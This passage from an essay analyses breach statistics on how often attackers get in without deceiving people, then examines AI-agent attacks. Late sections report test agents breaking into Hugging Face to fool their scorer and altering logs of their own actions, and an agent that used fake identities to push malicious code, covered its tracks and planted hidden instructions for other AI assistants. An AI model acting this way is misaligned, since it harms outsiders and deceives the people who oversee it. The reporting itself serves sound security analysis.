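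Neglect isn't deception, as in the earlier example of the unpatched mail server. An administrator who postpones an update may understand the risk, and would have postponed it even if the attacker had never existed. Developers also make mistakes without an attacker persuading them to, as happened at PaperCut. Its chief executive admits that the faulty access check came from code he had worked on himself, and that it had passed several security audits.

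### Compared with worms and phone exploits

Worms still infect the most computers. WannaCry infected more than 200,000, far more than the number of organisations known to have lost data through MOVEit. But one server can matter more than a thousand desktop computers if it holds the payroll records of several large employers. Known phone attacks have far fewer victims, though each gives the attacker an unusually complete view of one person's life.

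Exploits for business servers also seem to be cheaper than exploits for phones. The finder of the SharePoint flaws won a $100,000 contest prize, while a broker offered at least $5 million for a zero-click iPhone chain in 2024. Contest prizes are usually lower than brokers' prices, so the real gap is probably smaller. An n-day can cost much less than either, because attackers can study the software maker's fix to find the flaw.

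A phone exploit is the best of the three for reaching a particular person. To enter a particular organisation through its servers, an attacker needs a flaw in something the organisation exposes to the internet. Many attackers instead start with a flaw and break into whichever organisations have it. American prosecutors say that Chinese contractors "cast a wide net" for vulnerable computers and afterwards looked for information they could sell. Attackers with a fixed target need more patience, but a telecoms company has thousands of network devices, and they need to get into only one to start.

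## How often attackers get in without deceiving anyone

Slammer, BLASTPASS and the attack on MOVEit show that attackers can get in without deceiving anyone, but we can't tell from a few famous cases how often this happens. Nobody has a full list of the world's break-ins. The best figures come from companies that investigate them, and those companies disagree about whether attackers get in more often through exploits or through deception.

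### Two large counts in which exploits lead

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. The data came from Verizon's own investigators and from outside sources, including police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. Verizon counts an attack as a breach only if someone confirmed that data reached a person who shouldn't have it, so Slammer, which stole nothing, wouldn't count.

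Verizon analyzed the first step that investigators could identify in about 20,000 breaches, after excluding those caused by employees' mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. That step was exploiting a flaw in 31 percent of the breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier. It was phishing in 16 percent, credential abuse in 13 percent and pretexting in 6 percent. About a third of the breaches began in some other way.

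Exploits have overtaken credential abuse as the most common way in for the first time in the 19 editions of Verizon's report, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Credential abuse fell from 22 percent to 13 percent, but it would have been 16 percent if Verizon hadn't begun to count pretexting separately. Exploits would still have been almost twice as common. Help Net Security notes that the data predate the surge in attackers' use of AI to look for flaws, so AI probably didn't cause the rise in exploits.

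Exploitation rose in Verizon's figures, but phishing stayed at 16 percent and pretexting hardly changed. The figures therefore don't show hackers moving away from deception, although Verizon's website describes them as moving "from tricking people to exploiting systems".

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* draws on a different sample, the targeted attacks that the firm spent more than 500,000 hours investigating in 2025. Kutscher reports that attackers got in through an exploit in 32 percent of the cases where investigators could identify the way in. The next most common ways in were voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim by phone (11 percent); prior compromise, in which one group uses a foothold that another group had already gained (10 percent); stolen credentials (9 percent); and email phishing (6 percent). Exploits have led Mandiant's list for six years in a row.

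These are averages, and the figures vary widely by type of target. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts exploitation at 38 percent and phishing at 13 percent in manufacturing. In finance the two are nearly level, at 22 and 20 percent. Phishing was more common than exploits in Mandiant's investigations of cloud services, where customers rent software and computers that another company runs. Voice phishing started 23 percent of those cases, email phishing 15 percent, and exploits 6 percent. This is probably because the cloud company maintains most of the software, so the customer's accounts and staff are the easier way in.

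### Counts in which deception leads

Cisco Talos publishes quarterly figures from the cases its incident responders handle. In the first quarter of 2026, attackers got in by phishing in over a third of the cases where Cisco Talos could determine the method. They logged in with valid accounts in 24 percent and exploited internet-facing applications in 18 percent. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q2 2026* (2026) found phishing in more than half of all cases in the second quarter.

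These percentages rest on very few cases. Talos doesn't give the total for the first quarter, but its published list of techniques records phishing about five times and exploits of public-facing applications about three times. A sample of 17 cases would fit the percentages, since 3 out of 17 is 18 percent, 4 is 24 percent and 6 is 35 percent. If there were 17 cases, each one accounts for about six percentage points. Even if Talos's clients were a random sample of all victims, which they aren't, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 17 to 59 percent for phishing and from about 6 to 41 percent for exploits. These ranges overlap too much to tell which route was more common that quarter.

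Larger surveys also rank deception first. In its 2025 threat review, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, attributed about 60 percent of intrusions to phishing and about 21 percent to exploited flaws. In the British government's 2025 survey, 85 percent of the businesses that had noticed a breach or attack in the past year reported phishing. IBM's 2025 study of breach costs put phishing narrowly ahead of compromised suppliers, according to AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity*. Unit 42's assessment, mentioned earlier, also supports this ranking.

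### Why the counts disagree

The British survey covered attacks as well as breaches. A business that received a fraudulent email and deleted it could truthfully report an attack, and nearly every business receives such emails. Few would notice a failed exploit, because it arrives among thousands of other unwanted requests to a server and nobody has to read it. A survey of attempts will therefore show far more phishing than a survey of successful break-ins, even if both are accurate. In an appendix to Verizon's report, by contrast, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains that an attack enters the company's data only if it succeeds, someone notices it, and a sufficiently detailed record is available to a contributor.

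One campaign can also change the ranking. Talos's figures for exploits swung widely within a year:

- Exploits appeared in under 10 percent of cases in the second quarter of 2025, when phishing led with a third.
- They jumped to over 60 percent in the third quarter. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q3 2025* (2025) attributes most of the rise to ToolShell, the attack on SharePoint servers.
- They fell to nearly 40 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q4 2025* (2026), and to 18 percent early in 2026.

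The shift away from deceiving people in July 2025, and back in January, probably reflects one good exploit rather than a change in attackers' preferences. The exploit likely produced a wave of victims, which passed as they installed the fix. A yearly count reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. For example, the malware that Mandiant saw most often in 2025 came from a single campaign by the Cl0p gang against Oracle's business software.

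Counting by victim also gives mass exploitation extra weight. The Cl0p gang needed only one flaw to attack MOVEit, but that attack could add thousands of entries to a list of breaches. This may especially affect Verizon's latest edition, because its staff improved how they collect records in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. That improvement could account for some of the rise in exploitation from 20 to 31 percent.

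The companies also have different clients. High-tech firms were Mandiant's largest group in 2025, with 17 percent of investigations, followed by finance. Public bodies and health care each made up 24 percent of Talos's cases in early 2026. Companies usually hire outside investigators for incidents they can't handle alone, so Mandiant and Talos see few of the small frauds that a bank or an IT department can resolve quickly. Verizon covers a wider range of victims but leaves out attacks on people at home unless an organisation was also harmed.

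Investigators can't always find out how an attacker got in, and both Verizon and Mandiant leave unknown routes out of their percentages. This probably makes exploits look rarer than they are, because a phishing email may still be in someone's mailbox months later, when the logs that could reveal an exploit on a router are often gone. But deceptive phone calls also leave little evidence, so the size of the error is unknown.

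Two companies with identical cases could rank the routes differently if they grouped them differently. ENISA's phishing category includes malicious advertisements, which Mandiant counts under web compromise, a category that makes up 8 percent of its cases. Adding web compromise to voice and email phishing gives 25 percent. Adding insiders, most of whom got their jobs under false identities, gives 31 percent, almost level with exploits. Adding prior compromise, which often starts with a trick played by another gang, gives 41 percent. So exploits are Mandiant's largest single category, but attacks that used some kind of trick may well outnumber them.

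The companies that repeat these figures tend to choose the one that suits their products. Four of them commented on the Verizon and Talos reports in 2026:

- Tenable sells software that finds unpatched flaws, and it supplied some of Verizon's data. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) leads with the rise of exploitation.
- Abnormal AI sells email security. Kalfar (2026), in *62% of Breaches Involved the Human Element*, took his title from a different figure in the same report.
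- Enzoic sells a service that detects stolen passwords. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* quotes its chief executive, Mike Greene, who called the headline about exploits "a dangerous misread" because credential abuse appears in 39 percent of breaches.
- KnowBe4 sells training against phishing. KnowBe4's *Phishing Remains the Primary Initial Access Vector* (2026) reported Talos's figure for the second quarter of 2026.

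Each quoted a real number. Greene's 39 percent counts credential abuse at any stage of an attack, while the 13 percent counts it only as the first step. KnowBe4's use of "remains" is harder to defend, because exploits had led Talos's list in two of the previous three quarters.

### "Human element" doesn't mean "deceived"

The 62 percent that Kalfar quoted is the figure most likely to mislead readers about how often attackers rely on deception. Verizon recorded deception, manipulation or intimidation in only 21 percent of the same breaches. The 62 percent is higher because it counts every breach with a human element, which covers any unintentional part that a person played.

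In Verizon's previous edition, the category accounted for 60 percent of breaches. According to DomainTools, it included credential abuse (32 percent of breaches), social actions (23 percent), errors (14 percent), and people's interaction with malware (7 percent). These add up to more than 60 percent because one breach can involve several of them, for example when an employee gives a password to a fake website and the attacker then logs in with it.

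Credential abuse was therefore the largest component, and it includes the use of passwords that attackers guessed or found as well as those they obtained by lying. In the 2026 data, 62 percent of breaches involved the human element and 21 percent involved a recorded act of deception or pressure, so roughly two-thirds of the human-element breaches had no such record. Some of those probably involved a trick that investigators never discovered, but the 62 percent still can't be used as a count of deceived people.

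Two other figures from the same report are easy to confuse with the 21 percent. Verizon sorts every breach into a pattern according to its main features, and the social engineering pattern contains 3,814 of 22,624 breaches, or 17 percent. The report's cover also shows 17 percent, but its text has 16. The share is below 21 percent because breaches that involved some deception but mostly resembled a complex intrusion are placed in a different pattern. Phishing and pretexting together make up 22 percent of first steps, which is slightly higher because Verizon excluded errors and insider misuse from that calculation.

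### A range for entry without deception

Mandiant's categories can be sorted into deception and technical entry to give a lower and an upper limit on how often attackers get in without deceiving anyone, though they weren't designed for this. The only categories that are clear at first are exploits, which are technical, and the two kinds of phishing, which are deception.

| Way in | Share of cases | First sorting | What makes it uncertain |
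|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 32% | No deception | Some need the victim to open a file or link |
| Voice phishing | 11% | Deception | Little |
| Email phishing | 6% | Deception | Little |
| Other | 13% | Unclassified | Mixes guessed passwords and website flaws with tricks |
| Prior compromise | 10% | Unclassified | Depends on how the earlier group got in |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | Unclassified | The source of the password is often unknown |
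| Web compromise | 8% | Unclassified | Mixes false advertisements with silent attacks on browsers |
| Insiders | 6% | Unclassified | Mostly impostors, some bribed staff |
| Third-party compromise | 5% | Unclassified | Depends on how the attacker entered the other company |

Exploits account for 32 percent of these cases and phishing for 17 percent, which leaves 51 percent unclassified. The share of entries without deception is therefore between 32 percent, if every unclassified case involved deception, and 83 percent, if none did. This range assumes that the exploit and phishing cases were classified correctly.

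The lower limit of 32 percent needs a correction because some exploits work only after a lure. It falls to about 29 percent if one exploit in ten needed a lure, and to 24 percent if one in four did. The share that needed one is probably small. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were all in internet-facing business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and attackers could use them without logging in or getting anyone to click on anything.

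Some of the unclassified cases raise the lower limit again. Mandiant's "other" category includes brute force, in which a program tries many passwords until one works and nobody at the target is deceived. Brute force started 20 percent of the ransomware cases with a known way in, and ransomware made up 13 percent of all investigations, so brute-force ransomware cases alone make up about 2.6 percent of the total. If about one exploit in twelve needed a lure, adding these cases would roughly cancel out the correction for lures.

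The upper limit of 83 percent is certainly too high. Most of the insiders were North Korean IT workers who used false or stolen identities to get hired and would have had no access otherwise. Others were employees or contractors whom criminals had bribed, which counts as persuasion under the broad test. Grouping all the insiders with the deception cases lowers the upper limit to 77 percent.

The "other" category also contains a trick called ClickFix. A web page shows a fake check that the visitor is human, or a fake fix for some fault, with instructions to copy and run a command that installs malware. Kutscher names ClickFix and malicious advertisements as methods used by the groups that gain footholds and hand them to others. Much of the prior compromise category therefore probably began with deception too, and the true share is probably in the lower half of the range. A third to a half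 is a reasonable guess, though the published figures can't confirm it.

Verizon's data give a similar result. Entry without deception accounts for between 31 percent (exploits alone) and 78 percent (everything except phishing and pretexting, which make up 22 percent). The agreement is reassuring, but the two datasets are not fully independent because both companies counted victims of some of the same campaigns.

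These ranges cover only break-ins whose first step is known. If Mandiant's investigators had failed to find the way in for a third of all their cases, the original range would widen from 32–83 percent to 21–89 percent, because any share of that third could have involved deception. Even at the low end, about one break-in in five would have needed no deception.

The same arithmetic limits how common deception can be. In Mandiant's figures, deception started at most 68 percent of the cases, not counting any exploits that needed a lure. For the industry's claims of 70 to 98 percent to be true, nearly every doubtful case must have begun with a trick, and for the higher claims, most of the exploits must also have needed a lure. The weaker claim that deception starts more than half of all break-ins could still be true.

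### Where stolen passwords come from

Greene's complaint about the headlines has some merit because investigators often can't tell how an attacker got a password. One possible source is an infostealer, malware that collects the passwords saved on a computer.

Occasionally it is clear where attackers got their credentials. Cisco Talos investigated an attack in early 2026 in which someone had accidentally published an access token for GitHub, a service where programmers store code, on a public website, where it stayed for months. A group called Crimson Collective used the token to log in, searched thousands of the victim's code repositories for more secrets, and used some of those to copy data from the victim's cloud storage. This is a real version of the earlier invented case of the password in public code, and the group didn't have to deceive anyone. Verizon would probably still count it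 towards the human element in its statistics.

Infostealers are harder to classify. Many victims are tricked into installing one disguised as something else, such as a free copy of a paid program. But an infostealer can also arrive through an exploit or alongside other malware. Its origin is especially hard to trace when the infected computer is an employee's own and the employer does not monitor it.

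Verizon compared a large set of ransomware victims with records of leaked passwords. It found no leak in the previous year for 27 percent of them. Half of the rest had a leak within the 95 days before the attack became public. This makes it plausible that many ransomware gangs got in with leaked passwords, but a leak shortly before an attack could easily be a coincidence, because large organisations in the same data had about 20 leaks a year and small ones about seven.

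Ransomware gangs can also buy access from brokers who specialise in getting it. In the offers that Verizon studied, an ordinary account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300. A gang that buys a login deceives nobody at the target, but the broker may have deceived someone there to get it, which counts as deception under the test. Other brokers got in by technical means. Some were selling entry to Exchange servers through ProxyLogon and a related set of flaws, mostly two or three years after the flaws became public.

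The uncertainty about passwords has a limited effect on the estimate. Stolen credentials were the first known step in 9 percent of Mandiant's cases and 13 percent of Verizon's. If investigators learned that all of these credentials came from phishing, the upper limits would fall by 9 and 13 percentage points, but the lower limits wouldn't change.

### From email to the telephone

Email phishing fell from 22 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2022 to 17 percent in 2023, 14 percent in 2024 and 6 percent in 2025. Kutscher credits better automatic filters. Attackers responded partly by calling people instead, since a filter that scans messages for malicious links can't stop a phone call.

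One group, which Mandiant tracks as UNC3944 and which overlaps with the Scattered Spider gang, phoned companies' IT help desks and posed as employees locked out of their accounts. The callers asked staff to reset a password and change the settings for multi-factor authentication, the check a login requires beyond a password. This gets them past a protection that stops many thieves who have only a password. Ordinary training doesn't solve this problem, because the help desk's job is to help people who can't log in.

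Another group, UNC6040, called employees during the first half of 2025 and persuaded them to approve its altered version of a legitimate business application, which gave the group access to their employers' data. Months later, the victims received demands for money in exchange for keeping the data private.

In a scheme that Verizon describes as common, attackers sign an employee up for so many mailing lists that the inbox fills with junk. Someone claiming to be from the help desk then contacts the employee through Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program, and offers to fix the problem. If the employee agrees to share control of the computer, the attacker can use it without sending any malware.

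Tests suggest that people fall for phone attacks somewhat more often than for email attacks. In simulated attacks, the median rate was 1.4 percent for emails and about 2 percent for calls and text messages. But the phone figure comes from only 35 campaigns, compared with 8,395 for email, so the difference may not be reliable.

Mandiant separated voice phishing from email phishing more carefully in 2025 than before, so the trend is hard to measure exactly. The two together made up 17 percent of cases that year, more than the 14 percent recorded for email phishing in 2024. The sharp drop in email phishing is therefore weak evidence that attackers have given up on deceiving people.

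### Do the most serious attacks follow the same pattern?

These figures count every breach once, whether it exposes a dental clinic's appointments or a government's secrets. A takeover would depend on a few very well-protected systems, and the average breach may be a poor guide to how attackers would get into those.

Ransomware is one kind of attack that does serious damage. Among Mandiant's ransomware cases, 30 percent began with a prior compromise, 27 percent with an exploit and 20 percent with brute force. Stolen credentials and web compromise accounted for 10 percent each, and everything else for 3 percent. Exploits and brute force together make up 47 percent, so at least that share of cases needed no deception, apart from exploits that needed a lure. This minimum is higher than the one for Mandiant's cases as a whole. However, the groups behind the prior compromises had mostly got in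 through malicious or hacked websites, so deception could have started a large share of the remaining cases.

The ransomware attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025 disrupted its online sales for weeks and cost it an estimated £300 million. The company's chairman told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had got in by impersonation. But the attacks on Exchange and MOVEit harmed far more organisations without deceiving anyone.

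Spies are the closest comparison for an attacker that wants a particular, valuable target. Verizon found social engineering in about 25 percent of espionage incidents in its latest data, whereas its 2018 report found phishing in 70 percent of breaches linked to governments. The figures rest on different definitions, so they don't show a decline of that size. The newer figure suggests that spies often operate without deceiving anyone, although investigators may have missed some deception.

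The most important espionage cases may be missing from Verizon's data. The company acknowledges that it is less likely to capture classified breaches than publicly disclosed ones. A government that discovers an intruder in a military network has good reasons not to share how it happened.

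## What AI systems have done with and without deceiving people

Since the period covered by Verizon's latest data, security companies have described attacks in which AI agents did much of the hacking, and in a few cases nearly all of it. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task over many steps. The PaperCut attacks of August 2026 relied on agents, though a person still gave the orders.

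### From assistance to unattended attacks

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude had automated 80 to 90 percent of a Chinese espionage campaign. According to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), specialists had been warning for months that attacks run almost entirely by AI were 12 to 18 months away.

Google reported in May 2026 what may be the first known case of criminals using AI to discover a zero-day and write an exploit for it. The flaw would let them bypass two-factor authentication on a popular open-source system (Axios, *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*, 2026). An attacker who skips the second check normally still needs the password, so the exploit probably couldn't get them in by itself.

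In other cases, people still did some of the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking hacker who used the messaging app Telegram to direct an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent surveyed targets and their flaws by itself. But OODA Loop's *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks* attributes the confirmed impact to flaws that the hacker exploited by hand.

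Another group used AI agents inside an organisation's cloud systems to plan and run a campaign that collected thousands of other parties' credentials in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes automated scanning for vulnerable systems and mentions no phishing or other messages to anyone. The article doesn't report how the group got into the first organisation, so we can't tell whether the operation as a whole involved deception.

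### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. They named the system exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system continuously compares widely used software before and after each fix. It then works out what flaw the fix closed, writes an exploit, and launches it without waiting for a person. The agents that attacked PaperCut had found their flaw in a similar way, but in a single program that their operator had chosen.

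Two months earlier, Google had seen no such attack. Its reports until then had mainly described attackers using AI to speed up work that people directed, such as writing phishing messages.

Someone still had to set up exploit_agent. A configuration file, with comments in Russian, had instructions for where to enter the access keys for "auto-exploitation". Those comments are the main evidence that Russian speakers were responsible. Google didn't name a group or a government.

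Data on the operator's server suggested that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that the server held data stolen from victims, so some of the operator's attacks had worked. Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had broken into. The server also contained scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the stolen data may have come from those rather than from the system.

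AI hacking tools often leave traces that security teams can recognise, and some of the exploits they write don't work. On 21 October, for example, the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most failed and were probably AI-generated.

Neither Otto nor Matthews mentions phishing or any other trick in the exploit_agent attacks. The method is purely technical by design, but it works only on machines whose owners haven't yet installed a fix. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale.

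Attackers are also using more zero-days. Google counted 22 in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. That rise coincides with the spread of AI tools, but the count doesn't show how many of the flaws AI found.

### A zero-day in a medical-imaging program

The most detailed record of AI agents in a real attack comes from a control panel that the attacker left on the open internet without a password. Amazon's threat researchers found it on 10 September 2026. It contained the attacker's instructions and the agents' history, including their failures. The panel was part of Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents to reach a goal stated in ordinary language.

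Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, reports that the operator gave the agents a list of internet addresses belonging to universities in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents chose their own methods. They spent about 16 hours on one server without getting in. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that they took 148 actions in that attempt.

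The agents then compiled about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers. They spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, and none of them worked.

The agents got in through MONAI Label, a program that research teams use to label medical scans. By default it runs without a login. The agents went from studying how the program accepts requests to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, using a flaw that nobody had reported before. They gained full control of the machine only in a later session, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026).

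Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no fix for the flaw and no mention of it in public databases. The program's developers corrected the source code on 19 October but still hadn't released a fixed version a month later. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has added the flaw to its list.

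The operator intervened in one session to give the agents a route into a second university's network that ran the same program. Greig writes that the attacker breached this university too, whereas The Hacker News says Amazon believes this but hasn't confirmed it. Amazon has moderate confidence that the attacker was linked to China.

The agents got in by purely technical means, using a flaw they found themselves. Nobody has reported that the attack interrupted an essential service, so it wasn't serious by the standard used for the worms. The agents' failures are just as informative. After most of a day without success, they had the names of 80 people at the university, but they used them only to guess passwords. None of these reports mentions a message to any of the 80. The agents may have had no email account, or they may have taken a goal about machines as a reason to leave people alone.

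Other attackers also use Cairn. Google saw it in attacks on the American aerospace industry, and Gambit Security linked it to thieves who broke into online retailers.

### The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI and the AI Security Institute

Criminals or spies chose the targets in all of these attacks. In two other cases, AI agents attacked outsiders though the people testing them had not intended it.

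In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, through software flaws and exposed credentials. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the investigations that followed. OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking problems, some of which may have been impossible. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part.

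The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it and avoid detection. They also altered records of their own actions. OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened.

Forlini's account doesn't mention the agents deceiving or pressuring anyone to get in. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but it was software, and only people count under the test. The altered records might have misled any staff who read them, but the agents didn't need the alterations to enter Hugging Face.

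Later that month, agents in a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did try to deceive people. The Institute was running a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with 122 runs across seven models. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems, and it stopped every run within about an hour.

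AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, who approve changes to the code, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to accept its change. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

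The agent also sent messages and files to people outside the project to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One person who suspected a trick opened the code in an isolated environment. The Institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it thought several cases had come close, because avoiding harm had depended on people being careful.

By the earlier test, the attack on the open-source project was an attempt to get in by deception, because the code needed the maintainer's approval to enter the project. Nobody had instructed the agent either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them.

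Some of the agent's other attempts are harder to classify. It hid instructions where it thought other companies' AI coding assistants might read and obey them. According to ITPro, a criminal group called TeamPCP has similarly planted false information about code packages so that AI assistants recommend malicious ones to programmers. An assistant that obeys a hidden instruction has malfunctioned, and no person has been deceived. But a programmer who installs a package on the assistant's advice is acting on a false belief that the attacker created, which is much closer to ordinary deception.

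### How much the Institute's incident shows

The Institute advises caution about its findings. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended limits. The Institute thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

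The agent may also have thought, for some or all of the time, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. The Institute describes the evidence on this so far as mixed. If the agent did think so, its behaviour shows that it could plan a deception, but is weaker evidence of whether it would knowingly deceive a real person.

The numbers are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3 percent. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The Institute also tested the models in a configuration that isn't available to the public.

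### When an agent turns to people

An agent may attack software as long as it can find a usable flaw, and turn to people when a person controls the most promising route it can see. This would explain both July incidents. OpenAI's agents found flaws and exposed credentials, so they had no need to lie to anyone at Hugging Face. The Institute's agent was trying to change a project that accepted code only with a maintainer's approval, so it had to get a maintainer to approve its change.

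If this is right, better software security would lead AI agents to deceive people more often. That would support the view that staff are the weak point at well-defended organisations, but deception would still not be the first step everywhere.

There are several reasons to doubt this explanation. The Institute's agent sometimes misbehaved even when it had a proper solution, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents deceive only as a last resort. The agents at the East Asian universities were stuck for most of a day and, as far as anyone has reported, didn't write to anyone. Difficulty alone can't explain the contrast between the July incidents either, because OpenAI's agents and many of the Institute's had reason to think their tasks were impossible.

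The incidents also differed in other ways that could account for the result. An unreleased OpenAI prototype led the attack on Hugging Face, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, while nearly all the trouble at the Institute came from Mythos 5. Perhaps Mythos 5 is more likely to involve people. The Institute gave its agents internet access, whereas OpenAI's had to break out of their test environment. OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions it gave, so outsiders can't compare them with the Institute's.

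Both cases also became public because someone noticed them. A successful deception is less likely to be noticed than one that a suspicious maintainer rejects, so the known cases may understate how often or how well agents deceive people.

Two incidents with different models, tasks and rules can't separate these explanations, but a controlled experiment could. Researchers would run one model many times on the same task, varying only whether a technical route existed and whether the agent could contact a person. A consenting participant would play that person. Suppose the agent turned to people in 5 percent of runs when a technical route existed and in 20 percent when it didn't. Researchers would need about 75 independent runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

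### What tests of hacking skill have found

Simulated networks normally have no staff to deceive, so tests in them help show what AI can do by technical means. In April 2026, the Institute gave Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, ten attempts at a simulated network attack, and it completed the attack in three of them. Ten attempts are too few to measure its reliability precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

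In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence about Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It concluded that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. This uncertainty matters less for n-days than for zero-days, because the fix for an n-day helps an attacker find the flaw.

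The Institute also measures how long an attack would take a person and checks whether a model can complete it. According to *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*, Claude Opus 4.6 could carry out 30-minute attacks when it was released. By May 2026, the Institute's estimate for the newest models had reached three hours, while its earlier forecast was one hour. These tests limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. The models completed longer attacks when they were allowed more tokens, so an attacker who can pay for more computing may be able to exceed the three-hour estimate.

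The later attacks fill part of the gap that Epoch AI identified. The agents that found the MONAI Label flaw were working on a real server, against software nobody had prepared as a test. But the program, which ran at a university, had little protection, and one success after a day of failures doesn't show how often agents would find such a flaw elsewhere.

There is less evidence about whether AI systems hack better than they lie. The Institute's agent failed to win over the maintainer, but it was only one agent, dealing with people used to checking strangers' code. Google expects criminals to use agents for deception too. Google's *The evolving role of the red team* predicts that AI will make fake personas very cheap to run, and that an agent could spend a long time building a target's trust before sending the phishing message.

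### What an AI-made exploit costs

In November 2026, OpenAI published the cost of using AI to make exploits on a large scale. Its agents had searched the kernel of Linux, the operating system on most internet servers, for flaws so that Linux's developers could fix them. *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in 30 hours the agents examined 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them, and produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The run cost $1,213,430 at the prices OpenAI charges for its models, or $1,279 per working exploit.

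The $1,279 includes failed attempts, but not the cost of developing the model or the researchers' time reviewing the results. In June, OpenAI had reported only 24 exploits of this kind, from an earlier model. The two efforts probably differed in size, so the increase doesn't directly measure how much the models improved.

These 948 exploits raise the privileges of someone who can already run programs on a computer. To get that access, an attacker would first need another exploit or a stolen login. The phone exploit chains described earlier work in the same order.

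The MONAI Label attack shows where such an exploit could be useful. The flaw let the agents write files only with the permissions of the account that ran the program. This was eventually enough to give them full control of the university's server, but a more carefully configured server might have left them with a limited account. They could then have used an exploit like OpenAI's to gain full control.

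OpenAI's figures therefore don't show what it costs to break into a system from outside, but they weaken Epstein's 2019 argument that exploits take too much time and money to compete with fraudulent emails. A criminal would have needed a large team of specialists to find and exploit hundreds of kernel flaws. The price of an exploit that works from outside may not have fallen as far, because an outsider can reach much less of a system's code than a user who is already logged in.

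## Well-defended and isolated targets

Most of the victims described so far had postponed an update or ran a product in which someone had just found a flaw. A defender of the universal claim can reply that these victims were careless or unlucky, and that the systems that matter for a takeover are much better guarded. On this view, an attacker would have to deceive someone to get into a missile base, even though an attacker can get into a school through its printing software.

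Two earlier cases weaken this reply. ToolShell reached a few systems at the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, and Operation Triangulation infected the phones of malware researchers. But those servers and phones were online. An isolated, or "air-gapped", network is a harder test because it has no connection to the internet.

### Stuxnet

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in thousands of centrifuges, tall tubes that spin very fast. Small industrial computers called controllers ran the motors and valves, and engineers programmed the controllers from Windows computers. None of these computers was connected to the internet.

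Stuxnet, a worm that a Belarusian security company discovered in June 2010, sabotaged the centrifuges. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it together. Neither government has officially confirmed this.

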